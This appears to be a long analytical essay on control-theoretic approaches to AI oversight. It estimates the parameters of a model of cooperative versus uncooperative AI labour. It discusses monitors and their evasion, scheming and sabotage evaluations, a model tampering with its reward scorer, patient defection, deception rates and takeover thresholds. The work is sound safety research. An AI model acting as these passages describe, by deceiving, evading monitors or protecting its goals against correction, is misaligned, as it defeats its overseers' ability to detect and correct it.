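Interest in applying control theory to AI safety has grown since 2025, but only some of the work proves new results. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research needs formal control theory because its findings about particular models are hard to generalise and its safeguards are hard to combine. Perrier proposes a ten-layer stack, from hardware through training and behaviour to regulation, with separate measurements and controls for each layer.

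A worked example links two of these layers. In it, training changes a model's weights, with random noise, and a behaviour score is a fixed weighted sum of those weights plus more noise. Established theory gives the best way to estimate the weights from the score and the best correction to apply. The example proves nothing new, and for a real language model nobody knows a simple formula that links weights to behaviour. Perrier replies to such objections that control theory has tools for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can provide safety bounds. Such bounds are useful, however, only if someone can say how wrong the approximation might be.

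Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, do prove stability conditions. They consider an AI agent that controls a physical system, such as a vehicle, and can also change how it does so. It may adjust its controller, switch to another one, rearrange its workflow or revise its goals. Suppose that disturbances would die away at a rate γ if the agent changed nothing and responded without delay. The system remains stable if

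γ > a + b + βτ + ln(ν₁)/T₁ + ln(ν₂)/T₂

Here a is the loss of stability from adjusting the controller, and b is the loss from revising the design or goals. Both increase with the speed of the change and the system's sensitivity to it. The longest total delay is τ, and β is the sensitivity to delay. Each switch of controller can multiply a measure of the disturbance by up to ν₁, and T₁ is the average time between switches. The last term accounts for changes of workflow in the same way.

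Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget because every term on the right uses part of the same margin. For example, suppose γ is 1 per hour, adjustment uses 0.3, and delay uses 0.2. If each switch can double the disturbance and the agent changes nothing else, switches must be at least 1.4 hours apart on average. If the delay doubles, the minimum rises to 2.3 hours.

In one of the paper's simulations, two controllers were each stable alone but could become unstable when the agent switched between them too quickly. The theorem required at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulated system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. The two figures are close, but the system had only two variables. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that switches more often than it allows may still be stable. The paper also acknowledges that the condition's constants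 may be hard to estimate for language models.

In this theorem the AI is the controller, whereas in oversight it is usually the plant, the system being controlled. The result is more relevant to an AI overseer that retrains its monitors, replaces them and waits for slow tools. Each of these actions may be safe alone but unsafe in combination. If different agents are responsible for different terms, generally no single agent can check the whole budget.

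*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a generative model as a set of nested loops. The innermost loops run inside the model as it processes text, and the outermost is its interaction with the world. Inside the model, a sensor can be a simple formula that measures a feature such as toxicity from internal activity. If the measurement is outside a permitted range, an actuator makes the smallest change that brings it inside. In the outermost loop, an overseer sees only the model's outputs and can act only through its inputs. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider this loop the hardest to govern and recommend it as a last line of defence.

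Amo Alonso and Pavone take their techniques from existing work and describe the framework as "one useful vocabulary among several". Some of the techniques come with guarantees, including one that samples many possible interventions to estimate which outputs a user can make a model produce. When a small Gemma model had to write at a chosen level of formality, five turns of feedback could reach barely half of the range, though sampling can miss interventions that rarely work. An accurate sensor is little use if the actuator cannot produce the required change.

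### Bounds under late and noisy feedback

The most directly usable theorems concern the adjustable caution of Overman and Bayati, whose system becomes more cautious after each violation and slightly less so after each clean action. Let α be the target violation rate and C the number of adjustment steps, each of size η, between the initial level of caution and one that guarantees safety. With exact and immediate feedback, the violation rate over N decisions is at most

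α + (C + 1)/N

If feedback arrives up to D decisions late, the bound becomes α + (C + D + 1)/N. If feedback is immediate but contains random errors that average zero and have a typical size of σ, the original bound rises by σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/N) and holds with probability 1 − δ. With α = 5% and C = 10, the bounds are:

| Feedback | After 1,000 decisions | After 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and immediate | 6.1% | 5.1% |
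| Up to 50 decisions late | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Random errors, σ = 0.5, 95% probability | 10.0% | 6.3% |

Delay causes only temporary harm in the theorem, but in the release example it could make control impossible because uncorrected misbehaviour multiplies while developers wait. Violations add up in the theorem but don't cause further violations. The theorem also assumes that a harmless fallback action is always available, but an AI company may not have one if a misaligned system has already helped to train its successor.

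The noise result also depends on errors averaging out. If they don't, errors of at most 0.1 could keep the violation rate as much as ten percentage points above the target indefinitely. The paper acknowledges that even an exact bound on the long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because a single one could be too many.

### Staying inside a safe region

Johnston would like to use models such as the competing-pools one more for control than for forecasting. The control system would aim only to keep cooperative systems in the large majority, not to rescue a company from an unknown or bad state. Developers would first need separate grounds for believing that most of their AI labour was cooperative. Engineers often have a similar goal when they design a system, and look for a region that it cannot leave once it is inside.

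Johnston divides the possible states into green, orange and red. Measurements need to be trustworthy only in green and orange, because uncooperative systems might be corrupting them in red. Uncertainty about the true state must not grow over time, and developers must be able to measure and correct drift before it reaches red.

These requirements determine when developers must act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that red begins at an uncooperative share of 10%, that measurements can be wrong by two percentage points and that the share can rise by at most half a point a month. If measuring and correcting take six months, the share could rise by three points in that time, so developers must act once the reading reaches 5%. If the share could rise by 1.5 points a month, even acting at a reading of zero would be too late, and developers would need a shorter delay, slower growth or more accurate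 measurements.

Keeping a good state should be easier than restoring one, because in a good state the sensors and actuators still mostly work. Johnston argues that if uncooperative systems can sabotage only one in 50 pieces of research, they will struggle to prevent the discovery of a monitoring technique that would expose them. But a share of labour is a crude measure of influence, because one uncooperative system that maintains the monitors could do more damage than many that write ordinary code.

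The hardest case for the proposal is patient defection, in which AI systems behave well almost all the time and wait for a rare chance to gain power undetected. A small, constant amount would not take the company out of the green region, but a growing amount would. Johnston expects the cooperative majority, which has far more resources, to discover most deliberate ways of spreading it before the defectors do. If patient defection spread without deliberate effort, repeated audits of old models would often keep finding new faults for longer than before. Johnston presents these arguments as plausible defences rather than proof, and the whole proposal as a sketch.

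### When the plant models its controller

Ordinary control theory can handle large and unpredictable disturbances, but it assumes that the plant (the system being controlled) does not anticipate the controller and alter its readings accordingly. This assumption holds for a room with a thermostat, but an AI system might violate it, for example by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a training experiment in which a model could rewrite the program that scored its code. In control terms, the plant could manipulate the sensor. The model first tried to tamper with the program and failed, so it solved the tasks instead. It returned to tampering once that earned more reward than improving its solutions further.

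Suppose that in the release example, stronger correction teaches systems to hide, so that monitors catch only 1/(1 + 5K) of the excess. The effective gain is K/(1 + 5K), which is always below 0.2. Raising K from 1 to 10 increases it only from 0.17 to 0.196. If the excess grows by 20% or more per release, no amount of correction can contain it, even without delay.

Perrier suggests robust control and game theory for systems that exploit their objectives. Robust control is designed to handle the worst disturbance within stated limits, but nobody knows the limits of what a capable AI could conceal. Game theory models the AI as a player with incentives, so designers can look for ways to make cooperation with oversight worthwhile for it.

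*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) develops this approach. At each step, an AI chooses whether to act alone ("play") or ask, and at the same time a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can replace or stop the AI's proposed action only if the AI asks and the person oversees. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

The main theorem is that if the AI gains by playing instead of asking in some situation, the person does not lose, provided two conditions hold. First, the game must have a "potential", a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes behaviour. Second, the part of the person's value outside the potential must not fall when the AI asks less, which is called the ask-burden condition. The theorem follows because if playing benefits the AI, the potential must have risen, which also raises the person's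 value, and the second condition ensures that nothing else cancels that rise.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the person the same reward, but then the theorem adds little to the assumption that their interests coincide. A weaker guarantee covers interests that differ slightly. If each player's reward contains a private part of at most κ per step, a switch to playing that benefits the AI can lower the person's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − w), where w is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Small differences in interest can still add up to a serious loss. With w = 0.99, a private part of 0.125 allows a loss of 50, which was the penalty for a safety violation in the paper's grid-world experiment, where the penalty for asking was 0.1.

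In that experiment, a fixed policy that took efficient routes faced lava, which it had never encountered in training. Its overseer could only replace its move with a random safe one. The AI learned when to ask and the overseer learned when to oversee, and violations fell from about 15% to zero. In a second experiment, language models played both roles in tasks with digital tools, with no human participants. The AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones.

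The guarantee does not cover an AI that opposes oversight, since the person cannot intervene unless the AI asks. Overman and Bayati present the game as a model of cooperative agents. However, the conditions apply only to the layer that decides when to ask, so the policy underneath need not be safe. A developer could train a separate, more trusted model to make that decision. That model would still have to recognise danger in the plans of a more capable system, so the capability gap would remain.

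Even shared rewards do not guarantee that oversight survives. With the grid world's costs, including 0.1 for overseeing, the shared payoffs at a dangerous step are:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The outcome is far better when the AI asks and the person oversees, but if both have stopped, neither gains by changing alone. Asking becomes worthwhile once the chance of oversight exceeds 0.2%, which is the penalty for asking divided by the harm it could prevent. If oversight prevented the harm only 1% of the time, the threshold would be 20%. In the grid world, the players began by asking and overseeing about half the time, so the experiment did not test whether they could recover after oversight had lapsed.

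## Estimating the parameters from data

Both the forecasts and the control rules need measured or guessed numbers. For the competing-pools model, Johnston took these numbers from published audits and the system cards that AI companies issue with new models, and used judgment where neither source had them. AI assistants gathered most of the evidence. According to EleutherAI, the observed rate of misbehaviour is the only one of the model's time-varying quantities that is based directly on data.

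### Observed misbehaviour

OpenAI has run a monitor over large samples of ChatGPT conversations that reads the model's reasoning and flags deception, which includes inventing citations, misreporting what a tool returned, and sounding more confident than the reasoning justified. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses by the older model o3 and 2.1% of those by GPT-5 Thinking. In the GPT-5.2 card, the company reported 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. EleutherAI describes this series as running from 4.8% to 1.6%, which omits the rise to 7.7% in between.

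On an internal set of labelled conversations, the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of its flags were correct. The 81% may not hold in ordinary traffic, because if deception is rarer there, false alarms would make up more of the flags. If, for example, one in ten of the labelled conversations was deceptive, the monitor flagged about 2.2% of the honest ones. The same false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic could produce all of GPT-5 Thinking's 2.1% without any deception. OpenAI also counts minor and serious deception together.

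Google DeepMind tested behaviour closer to AI development. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) had an AI auditor simulate 17 settings in which a coding or research agent had some incentive to commit sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in 2–3% of the runs. According to the company's post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the rate rose to as much as 8% when the auditor tried to provoke them. Much of the misbehaviour came from models playing along with a scenario they had recognised as fictional, or pursuing a goal too eagerly. In one scenario, where an agent summarised a budget that recommended replacing it, deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%.

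The rate fell close to zero in more realistic settings without such nudges. In a companion study, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks from Google's own alignment research, including work on code that monitors models like Gemini. They saw no scheming unless a prompt encouraged it.

Johnston concludes from OpenAI's production figures and Google DeepMind's simulations that the observed rate of misbehaviour is between 1% and 5%, and uses 2.5% as the central value. The simulations deliberately include incentives to misbehave, so they probably overstate the rate. But the evaluation group METR has found that models cheat more on difficult problems, which are more common in frontier AI research than in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so the rate in that research may be higher. Johnston did not adjust for either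 effect.

Data from agents that work on AI would be better. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that reviews tens of millions of sessions by OpenAI's internal coding agents. The most common kinds of misbehaviour, such as getting around restrictions, each appeared in less than 1% of traffic, and the system detected no scheming or sabotage. These figures are compatible with a total of 2.5% or much less.

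Pre-release tests may be less informative about the newest models, which more often recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for scheming, found more of this awareness in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the AI news outlet Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Gemini usually behaved better when it recognised an evaluation, but it sometimes misbehaved because it interpreted the scenario as a test of its ability to deceive.

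### The observed fraction

Calculating the true rate of misbehaviour from the observed rate requires knowing what fraction monitors catch. Johnston uses 50%, with a range of 30% to 90%. An observed rate of 2.5% then means a true rate between 2.8% and 8.3%.

The range comes from experiments in which agents hide a side task and monitors try to catch them. Results depend mostly on what the monitors can see and how much computing power they have. These experiments measure how well monitors detect misbehaviour that the researchers planted, so they cannot include kinds that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's figure of 84% has the same limitation, because somebody first had to recognise the labelled conversations as deceptive. The oversight curves measured in games don't help much either, since they give win rates against opponents following a prompt.

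EleutherAI also cites cybersecurity, where the share of intrusions that organisations detect themselves has stayed near 43% for a decade, even though the typical detection delay fell from about 205 days to 11. But this share excludes intrusions that nobody ever discovers, which the model would count as unobserved misbehaviour. Its agreement with Johnston's 50% is therefore weak support for that figure.

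Tests with deliberately misaligned models come closer to measuring detection, but they are small. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without training them to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and raised no false alarm about two benign models. A method that detected only 37% of such models would still detect all three about one time in 20. Models that hid their aims would presumably be harder to detect.

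OpenAI's internal monitoring system caught every incident that staff had reported and some that they had missed. This is encouraging, but incidents that people notice and report are probably the easiest to catch.

This fraction may be falling. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), in a section added in April 2026, describes GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning as somewhat less informative to monitors than GPT-5 Thinking's. A flaw in the test caused some of the apparent decline, but in other cases the decline appeared genuine. For example, the model's reasoning included a statement that it should not use a hint telling it to underperform, yet it became more likely to choose a wrong answer. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is also less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that frontier models in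 general are becoming harder to oversee.

These trends fit poorly with the central estimate, which assumes that the observed fraction is already in balance and would stay at 50% if nearly all AI labour were cooperative. Johnston has no direct evidence for this balance and argues only that AI development has gone on long enough to reach it.

The data on the strength of active evasion are only indirect. EleutherAI cites the trend in how long intruders go undetected, but that trend also depends on attackers' strategies and the mix of incidents. The central value of 2, which favours evasion over monitoring, rests mainly on the argument that an uncooperative system would probably try harder than a cooperative one. A single failed evasion could be the end of an uncooperative system, while a cooperative system loses less from a missed detection. Johnston sees no strong reason to prefer 2 to 10,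 but considers 100 very unlikely.

### The fix rate

Anthropic publishes audit scores for several generations of its Claude models, measured with Petri. An AI auditor puts a model through simulated situations, and a judge model scores its misaligned behaviour from 1 to 10. Johnston took the scores from five model cards, subtracted 1 so that the best possible score became zero, and fitted an exponential decline. The adjusted score halved about every four months. Dividing a doubling time of five months for AI labour by this half-life gives the fix rate of roughly 1.27.

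The competing-pools model counts tasks, so it needs the rate of misbehaviour, but Johnston's method uses average scores, which also depend on severity. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 90% of transcripts, which score 1, and badly in the other 10%, which score 7. Its average is 1.6. The average would fall to 1.3 if misbehaviour became half as common, or if it stayed just as common but the bad transcripts scored 4 instead of 7. Johnston's method would record the same improvement in both cases, although in the second the misbehaviour has only become milder.

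The scores could also fall because newer models conceal more or recognise the audit. EleutherAI accounts for concealment in the observed fraction rather than the fix rate, which is sensible in principle, but audit scores alone cannot separate the two. The scores could instead understate the fix rate if new kinds of misbehaviour keep entering the audit's range while developers fix the old ones.

OpenAI's deception figures offer a rough check on Anthropic's half-life of four months. The flagged rate fell from 4.8% for o3 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, about eight months later, which gives a half-life of around five months. But this apparent agreement depends on which models are compared. The rate for GPT-5.1 Thinking, one model earlier, was 7.7%, so the same calculation ending there would have shown misbehaviour increasing.

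The doubling time adds as much uncertainty as the half-life. Johnston uses two proxies to estimate its range. Revenue at leading AI companies grew about 3.2-fold a year, doubling every 7.2 months. Computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency grew 10- to 15-fold a year, doubling every 3 to 3.6 months. Neither proxy measures how much AI contributes to AI development. With the half-life held at four months, doubling times of three to seven months give fix rates of 0.75 to 1.75.

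### Leakage

Nobody has measured leakage. Johnston infers it from the production equations by assuming that today's uncooperative share of 5% is in equilibrium. For the share to hold steady, accidents must produce about 0.36 units of uncooperative labour, after allowing for fixes and self-propagation. People and cooperative AI together amount to 5.95 units of labour, so their leakage rate is 0.36/5.95, or about 0.061. EleutherAI uses 0.062.

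The result is nearly proportional to the observed rate of misbehaviour. The table keeps everything else at its central value.

| Observed misbehaviour | True share, if monitors catch half | Implied leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.005 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.024 |
| 2.5% | 5% | 0.061 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.12 |

Johnston's range for observed misbehaviour, 1% to 5%, is therefore consistent with both containment and eventual takeover. Containment requires leakage from AI below about 0.03, and takeover eventually follows if leakage is above about 0.08.

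The leakage estimate isn't very sensitive to the equilibrium assumption. If the true share were instead falling by 22% for each unit of growth in AI labour, the steepest fall in EleutherAI's main range, the implied leakage would be 0.052. The estimate isn't very sensitive to the size of the human contribution either. Johnston estimates that AI speeds up its developers by 20%. Anthropic staff reported 50%, which Johnston discounts because METR found that developers overstate such gains. The size of the discount is a guess, but using 50% would give a leakage of 0.053.

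A more serious problem is that these data are mostly about people. The long-run outcome depends on leakage from AI, but AI does only a sixth of the work at the starting point. If AI leaked twice as much as people, at 0.124 instead of 0.062, today's equilibrium share of uncooperative labour would be 5.9% instead of 5.1%, and monitors that caught half of it would observe 3.0% instead of 2.6%. No existing measurement could detect that difference, yet the higher leakage rate is well into the range where uncooperative labour eventually takes over. Johnston sets the two rates equal because there is no evidence that either is higher.

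Research on how alignment training generalises gives some indication of what AI leakage might be. In experiments on older Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test with fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Good behaviour can carry over to very different situations, but whether it does depends on the training method. A developer who looked only at the test would not know which method had worked.

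Jack Lindsey is less optimistic in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, leakage could rise as AI systems take on unfamiliar work. Fixes would also be less effective. The model assumes that they intercept new leakage as effectively as established misbehaviour, but EleutherAI concedes that they may generalise less well to new domains. Neither source gives a leakage rate, and nobody has yet shown how to derive one from such results.

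### Self-propagation

Self-propagation is even harder to estimate, although the measurement is easy to describe. If there were no leakage and no fixes, and each generation completely replaced the one before, self-propagation would be the factor by which the odds of uncooperative behaviour change between generations. For example, if 10% of tasks were uncooperative in one generation and 12% in the next, the odds would rise from 0.111 to 0.136, and self-propagation would be 1.23.

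Self-propagation must be estimated precisely, because a value of 1.04 instead of 1 is enough to turn the central path into eventual takeover. Starting from 10%, the two values lead to levels that differ by 0.36 percentage points after one generation. An auditor would have to check about 57,000 tasks in each generation for that difference to reach two standard errors. Automated monitors could check that many, but a rise in the observed fraction from 50% to 52% over the same period would produce the same apparent difference.

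Johnston bases the central value of 1 on two general arguments. The first is that new training pipelines inherit most of their content from old ones, so both good and bad tendencies persist. The second is that if one pool finds a successful strategy for spreading, the other may be able to copy it. Neither argument implies a specific number, and Johnston calls 1 a starting point. Several experiments from 2026 examine parts of the process.

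**Training on a model's own output.** *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies open models that initially refused, or answered safely, each of 20 harmful requests. In self-distillation, one copy of a model teaches another. The teacher sees the request plus an extra cue, and the student learns to match the teacher's word predictions without seeing the cue. The updated student becomes the next teacher. The cue was harmless, such as the word "Excellent" or the sentence "I like Owls".

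After repeated rounds, the models complied with many kinds of harmful requests that were not in the training set. With "Excellent" as the cue and the teacher writing the training answers, compliance on a 440-question test rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. When the student wrote the answers instead, compliance reached 47–57%. The effect was larger in bigger models. It also appeared when a simulated user gave feedback and praised the model's refusals, though compliance then reached at most 64%. Neither the cue "Do not help with my request" nor training on randomly chosen harmless requests produced the effect, but the researchers could find particular harmless requests that did.

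Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that each round amplifies the change. In the terms of the competing-pools model, the process starts as leakage, because the first teacher has no misbehaviour to pass on, and its later growth resembles self-propagation. But the percentages come from the stage of training at which each model was most compliant, excluding models that had begun to produce nonsense. They therefore show how far the process can go but are little help in estimating its speed per generation. Complying with harmful requests is also different from undermining oversight, and real developers would test a model before making it the next teacher.

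**Inheritance through instructions.** The clearest case of successors inheriting a fault is an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, described in the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of rewriting. A contaminated benchmark led the first agent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark. This is good evidence for the momentum that Johnston describes, but it does not show that the instruction spread faster than useful ones. Pu and colleagues also find that studies of systems that revise their own improvement methods measure capability gains more directly than they measure whether safety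 constraints and human control survive.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measured drift during self-improvement by having an 8-billion-parameter model revise its work on 189 tasks, for up to 20 cycles each. Its drift index combined changes in the output's meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution. Drift rose early, levelled off after three to five cycles, and averaged 0.32 to 0.35 across three kinds of task, below a danger threshold of 0.44. The trend was flat or downward on 121 tasks and upward on 68. Code quality rose by 18%, but truthfulness improved by only 4%, and the truthfulness tasks accounted for all 170 violations of the study's constraints, most of them fabrications.

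These results are less reassuring than they look, because the procedure stopped a run whenever drift passed the threshold, which helps keep the average below it. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many tasks converged, 27.5% in some places and 91.5% in others. An index of how much the output has changed is a poor measure of misalignment, because better answers also differ from earlier ones. At most, the study suggests that drift need not compound when somebody measures it and stops the run in time.

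**Conformity among agents.** Traits can also spread between systems that exist at the same time. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one agent from a group, told it the other agents' opinions, and asked which of two opinions it supported. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (all for the second opinion) to 1 (all for the first). Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

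P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own leaning. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, and it has a known consequence. When β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak enough, a group can stay stuck on the opinion that its members would not otherwise prefer. With β = 2, for example, this happens if h is between −0.27 and 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for one Gemma model, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

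De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that never changed their minds. When the choice was between two opinions about gender, 35 stubborn agents flipped a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after they left. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. They describe the numbers needed to tip a group as small, but 35 stubborn agents made up 41% of the enlarged group, far above the share of uncooperative agents that developers would hope to contain.

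This is a measured tipping point of the kind that appears in the toy model of misbehaving systems. However, it concerns opinion within a fixed group of agents with no memory, and "misaligned" means only that the group goes against its usual preference. The result doesn't give the rate at which one generation of AI systems passes a trait to the next. It does suggest that a model of the loop should let misbehaviour spread among agents that work side by side, which the competing-pools model leaves out.

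**Deliberate protection of goals.** Self-propagation would probably be higher if AI systems tried to influence their own training. Apollo Research reported an early sign of this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026). GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, which would help the cooperative pool. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Estimating self-propagation would also require data on how often such reasoning changes a successor's behavior.

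Together, these studies make it hard to argue that self-propagation is close to zero in every setting. They do not show whether it is above or below 1, because none compares how well cooperative and uncooperative traits survive the same development process.

### AI help with oversight

The model assumes that AI labour is as good at monitoring, relative to building AI, as human labour is. The evidence so far on AI's ability to do oversight research is mixed.

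In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This supports the hope that AI labour will speed up fixes for known problems. Measurability was important because it let the agents try many methods and see which ones lowered a score.

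AI systems do worse when they have to judge research without such a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With so few pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the original 60% is just under two standard errors above chance. The 17-point gap between that model and people is more convincing.

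The two results correspond to different parts of the equations. Automated researchers could raise the fix rate, which applies to misbehaviour that monitors have already documented. Finding undocumented misbehaviour depends more on choosing what to investigate, and the evidence that AI matches people at this is weak. If AI labour speeds up fixing but not discovery, its benefit is limited, since even instant fixing leaves the long-run share at about 8%. However, *TASTE* tests discovery only indirectly, because a model might recognise suspicious behaviour well and still judge research proposals badly.

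### Whether one number is enough

All of these estimates assume that misbehaviour can be added up into a single share. GPT-5.2 Thinking shows why this is difficult. Compared with GPT-5.1 Thinking, its deception rate in production traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, the rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%, and on questions about missing images that demanded an answer in a strict format, it rose from 34% to 89%. An index of only the production and coding rates would show improvement if coding had less than 43% of the weight, and deterioration if it had more. OpenAI adds that some of the cases counted as coding deception were arguably benign, because the model had built a whole codebase from scratch when the task did not match the existing one.

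*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reported that recognising a test sometimes made Gemini safer and sometimes less safe. In the discussion below the Gram post, a reader asked which effect was larger. One of the post's writers replied that any total would depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, and that for auditing in general they preferred specific analysis to averaging complicated behaviour into a few numbers. A commentary on OpenAI's newest system card, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, objects more strongly to general claims about alignment based on tests of everyday use. It argues that if a company means a model did better on the evaluations, it should say only that.

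EleutherAI defines its share more narrowly than "misalignment", which answers part of the objection. The share would exclude an invented answer about a missing image, because such an answer does not make later systems harder to oversee. But the estimate uses general misbehaviour as a stand-in, so it is less precise than the definition.

Another objection is that nobody yet knows all the relevant kinds of misbehaviour, so a list that looks complete now could omit whatever matters most in two years. EleutherAI replies that its definition relies on later, more mature audits. As auditing tools improve, developers can run them on old models and revise the old estimates. They can then compare all generations by the latest standard.

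The same procedure can measure the observed fraction. Suppose the audits available when a model was new found misbehaviour in 2.5% of its tasks, and two later generations of audits found 3.5% and 4.1%. The second increase is two fifths smaller than the first. If the increases kept shrinking at that rate, the total would level off at 5%, and the original audits would have caught half of the misbehaviour. But if the third figure were 4.3%, the total would level off at 7.5%, and the original audits would have caught only a third. A usable estimate therefore needs either very accurate measurements or enough generations of audits to show the levelling off.

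EleutherAI found the first part of this pattern in Anthropic's model cards, but no one has yet observed the levelling off. Misbehaviour scores for the same Claude models tended to rise with newer versions of Petri. This fits the idea that better tools find more misbehaviour, but Anthropic also changed the judge models from card to card, and a stricter judge would raise the scores too. The scores are approximate, because AI assistants read them off bar charts with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 points.

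Levelling off would not be conclusive either, because it could mean that auditors had found nearly everything or that their methods had stopped improving. Johnston therefore asks for a second sign, that new audits keep finding new misbehaviour in new models. A capable adversary could in principle imitate both signs by controlling what it reveals, although this balance would be hard to maintain. Newer audits may also put old models in situations they never met in use, so auditors need a record of the original work. Saving the model's weights, tools and instructions is feasible, but an agent's web searches are hard to reproduce.

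Re-auditing is a good answer to the objection that the definition is arbitrary, but a weaker answer to the objection that one number hides too much, because even in a better audit, the auditors have to weigh a faked test result against a minor overstatement. Using separate series for a few kinds of behaviour, each re-audited in the same way, would avoid some of these comparisons but would add parameters to estimate.

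### The evidence for each parameter

| Parameter | Central value | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% | OpenAI's production monitoring and Google DeepMind's simulated audits | Moderate for general misbehaviour, weak for the kind that spreads |
| Observed fraction | 50% | Tests with planted misbehaviour, 30–90% | Weak |
| Fix rate | 1.27 | Decline in Anthropic's audit scores, halving about every four months | Moderate for the decline, weak as a rate |
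| Doubling time of AI labour | 5 months | Growth in revenue, computing power and algorithmic efficiency | Moderate for the proxies, weak for AI's share of development |
| Leakage from people | 0.062 | Inferred from the current share, assuming equilibrium | Weak |
| Leakage from AI | 0.062 | Set equal to people's; experiments on generalisation point both ways | Very weak |
| Self-propagation | 1 | General arguments; experiments show that faults can grow or persist but give no rate | Very weak |
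| Evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | Argument about each side's effort; indirect data from cybersecurity | Very weak |
| AI's skill at monitoring relative to people's | 1 | Success on measurable failures, poor results on *TASTE* | Weak |

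## Whether a model could give warning in time

The competing-pools model is too uncertain to forecast how AI development will end, but a warning system only has to show that development has left a safe path while there is still time to change course. EleutherAI built its model as a proof of concept for part of such a system and thinks a useful version is feasible.

### What a flat record can hide

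Monitors report how often they observe misbehaviour. In the model, this reading is the product of two unknowns:

reading = observed fraction × true uncooperative share

If monitors report that 2.5% of AI labour is uncooperative, the true share could be 5% with monitors catching half of it, or 25% with monitors catching a tenth. Both cases produce the same readings, so collecting more readings of the same kind cannot tell them apart, which statisticians call an identification problem.

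Trends are just as ambiguous. Suppose the true share starts at 5% and grows by 20% with each release, while the observed fraction starts at 50% and falls by a sixth each time. The two changes cancel, so the reading stays at 2.5%. After nine releases, the true share has reached 26% and the observed fraction has fallen to 10%. This could happen in practice, since Taylor and colleagues reported weakening monitorability.

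If false alarms are rare, the true uncooperative share must be at least as high as the reading. AISI calls its own figures for cheating by AI models "lower-bound estimates" because its monitor may miss some cases. A reading of 20% would therefore almost prove that the share was above EleutherAI's 10% high-risk line, but even a very low reading could not prove that it was below.

Observers need more information to resolve the ambiguity. They can estimate the observed fraction separately, for instance by re-auditing old AI models with newer tools. A mathematical model can also help by ruling out some combinations. In EleutherAI's equations, the observed fraction changes only as monitoring and evasion accumulate, which limits how far it can fall at any given time.

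### Simple warning rules

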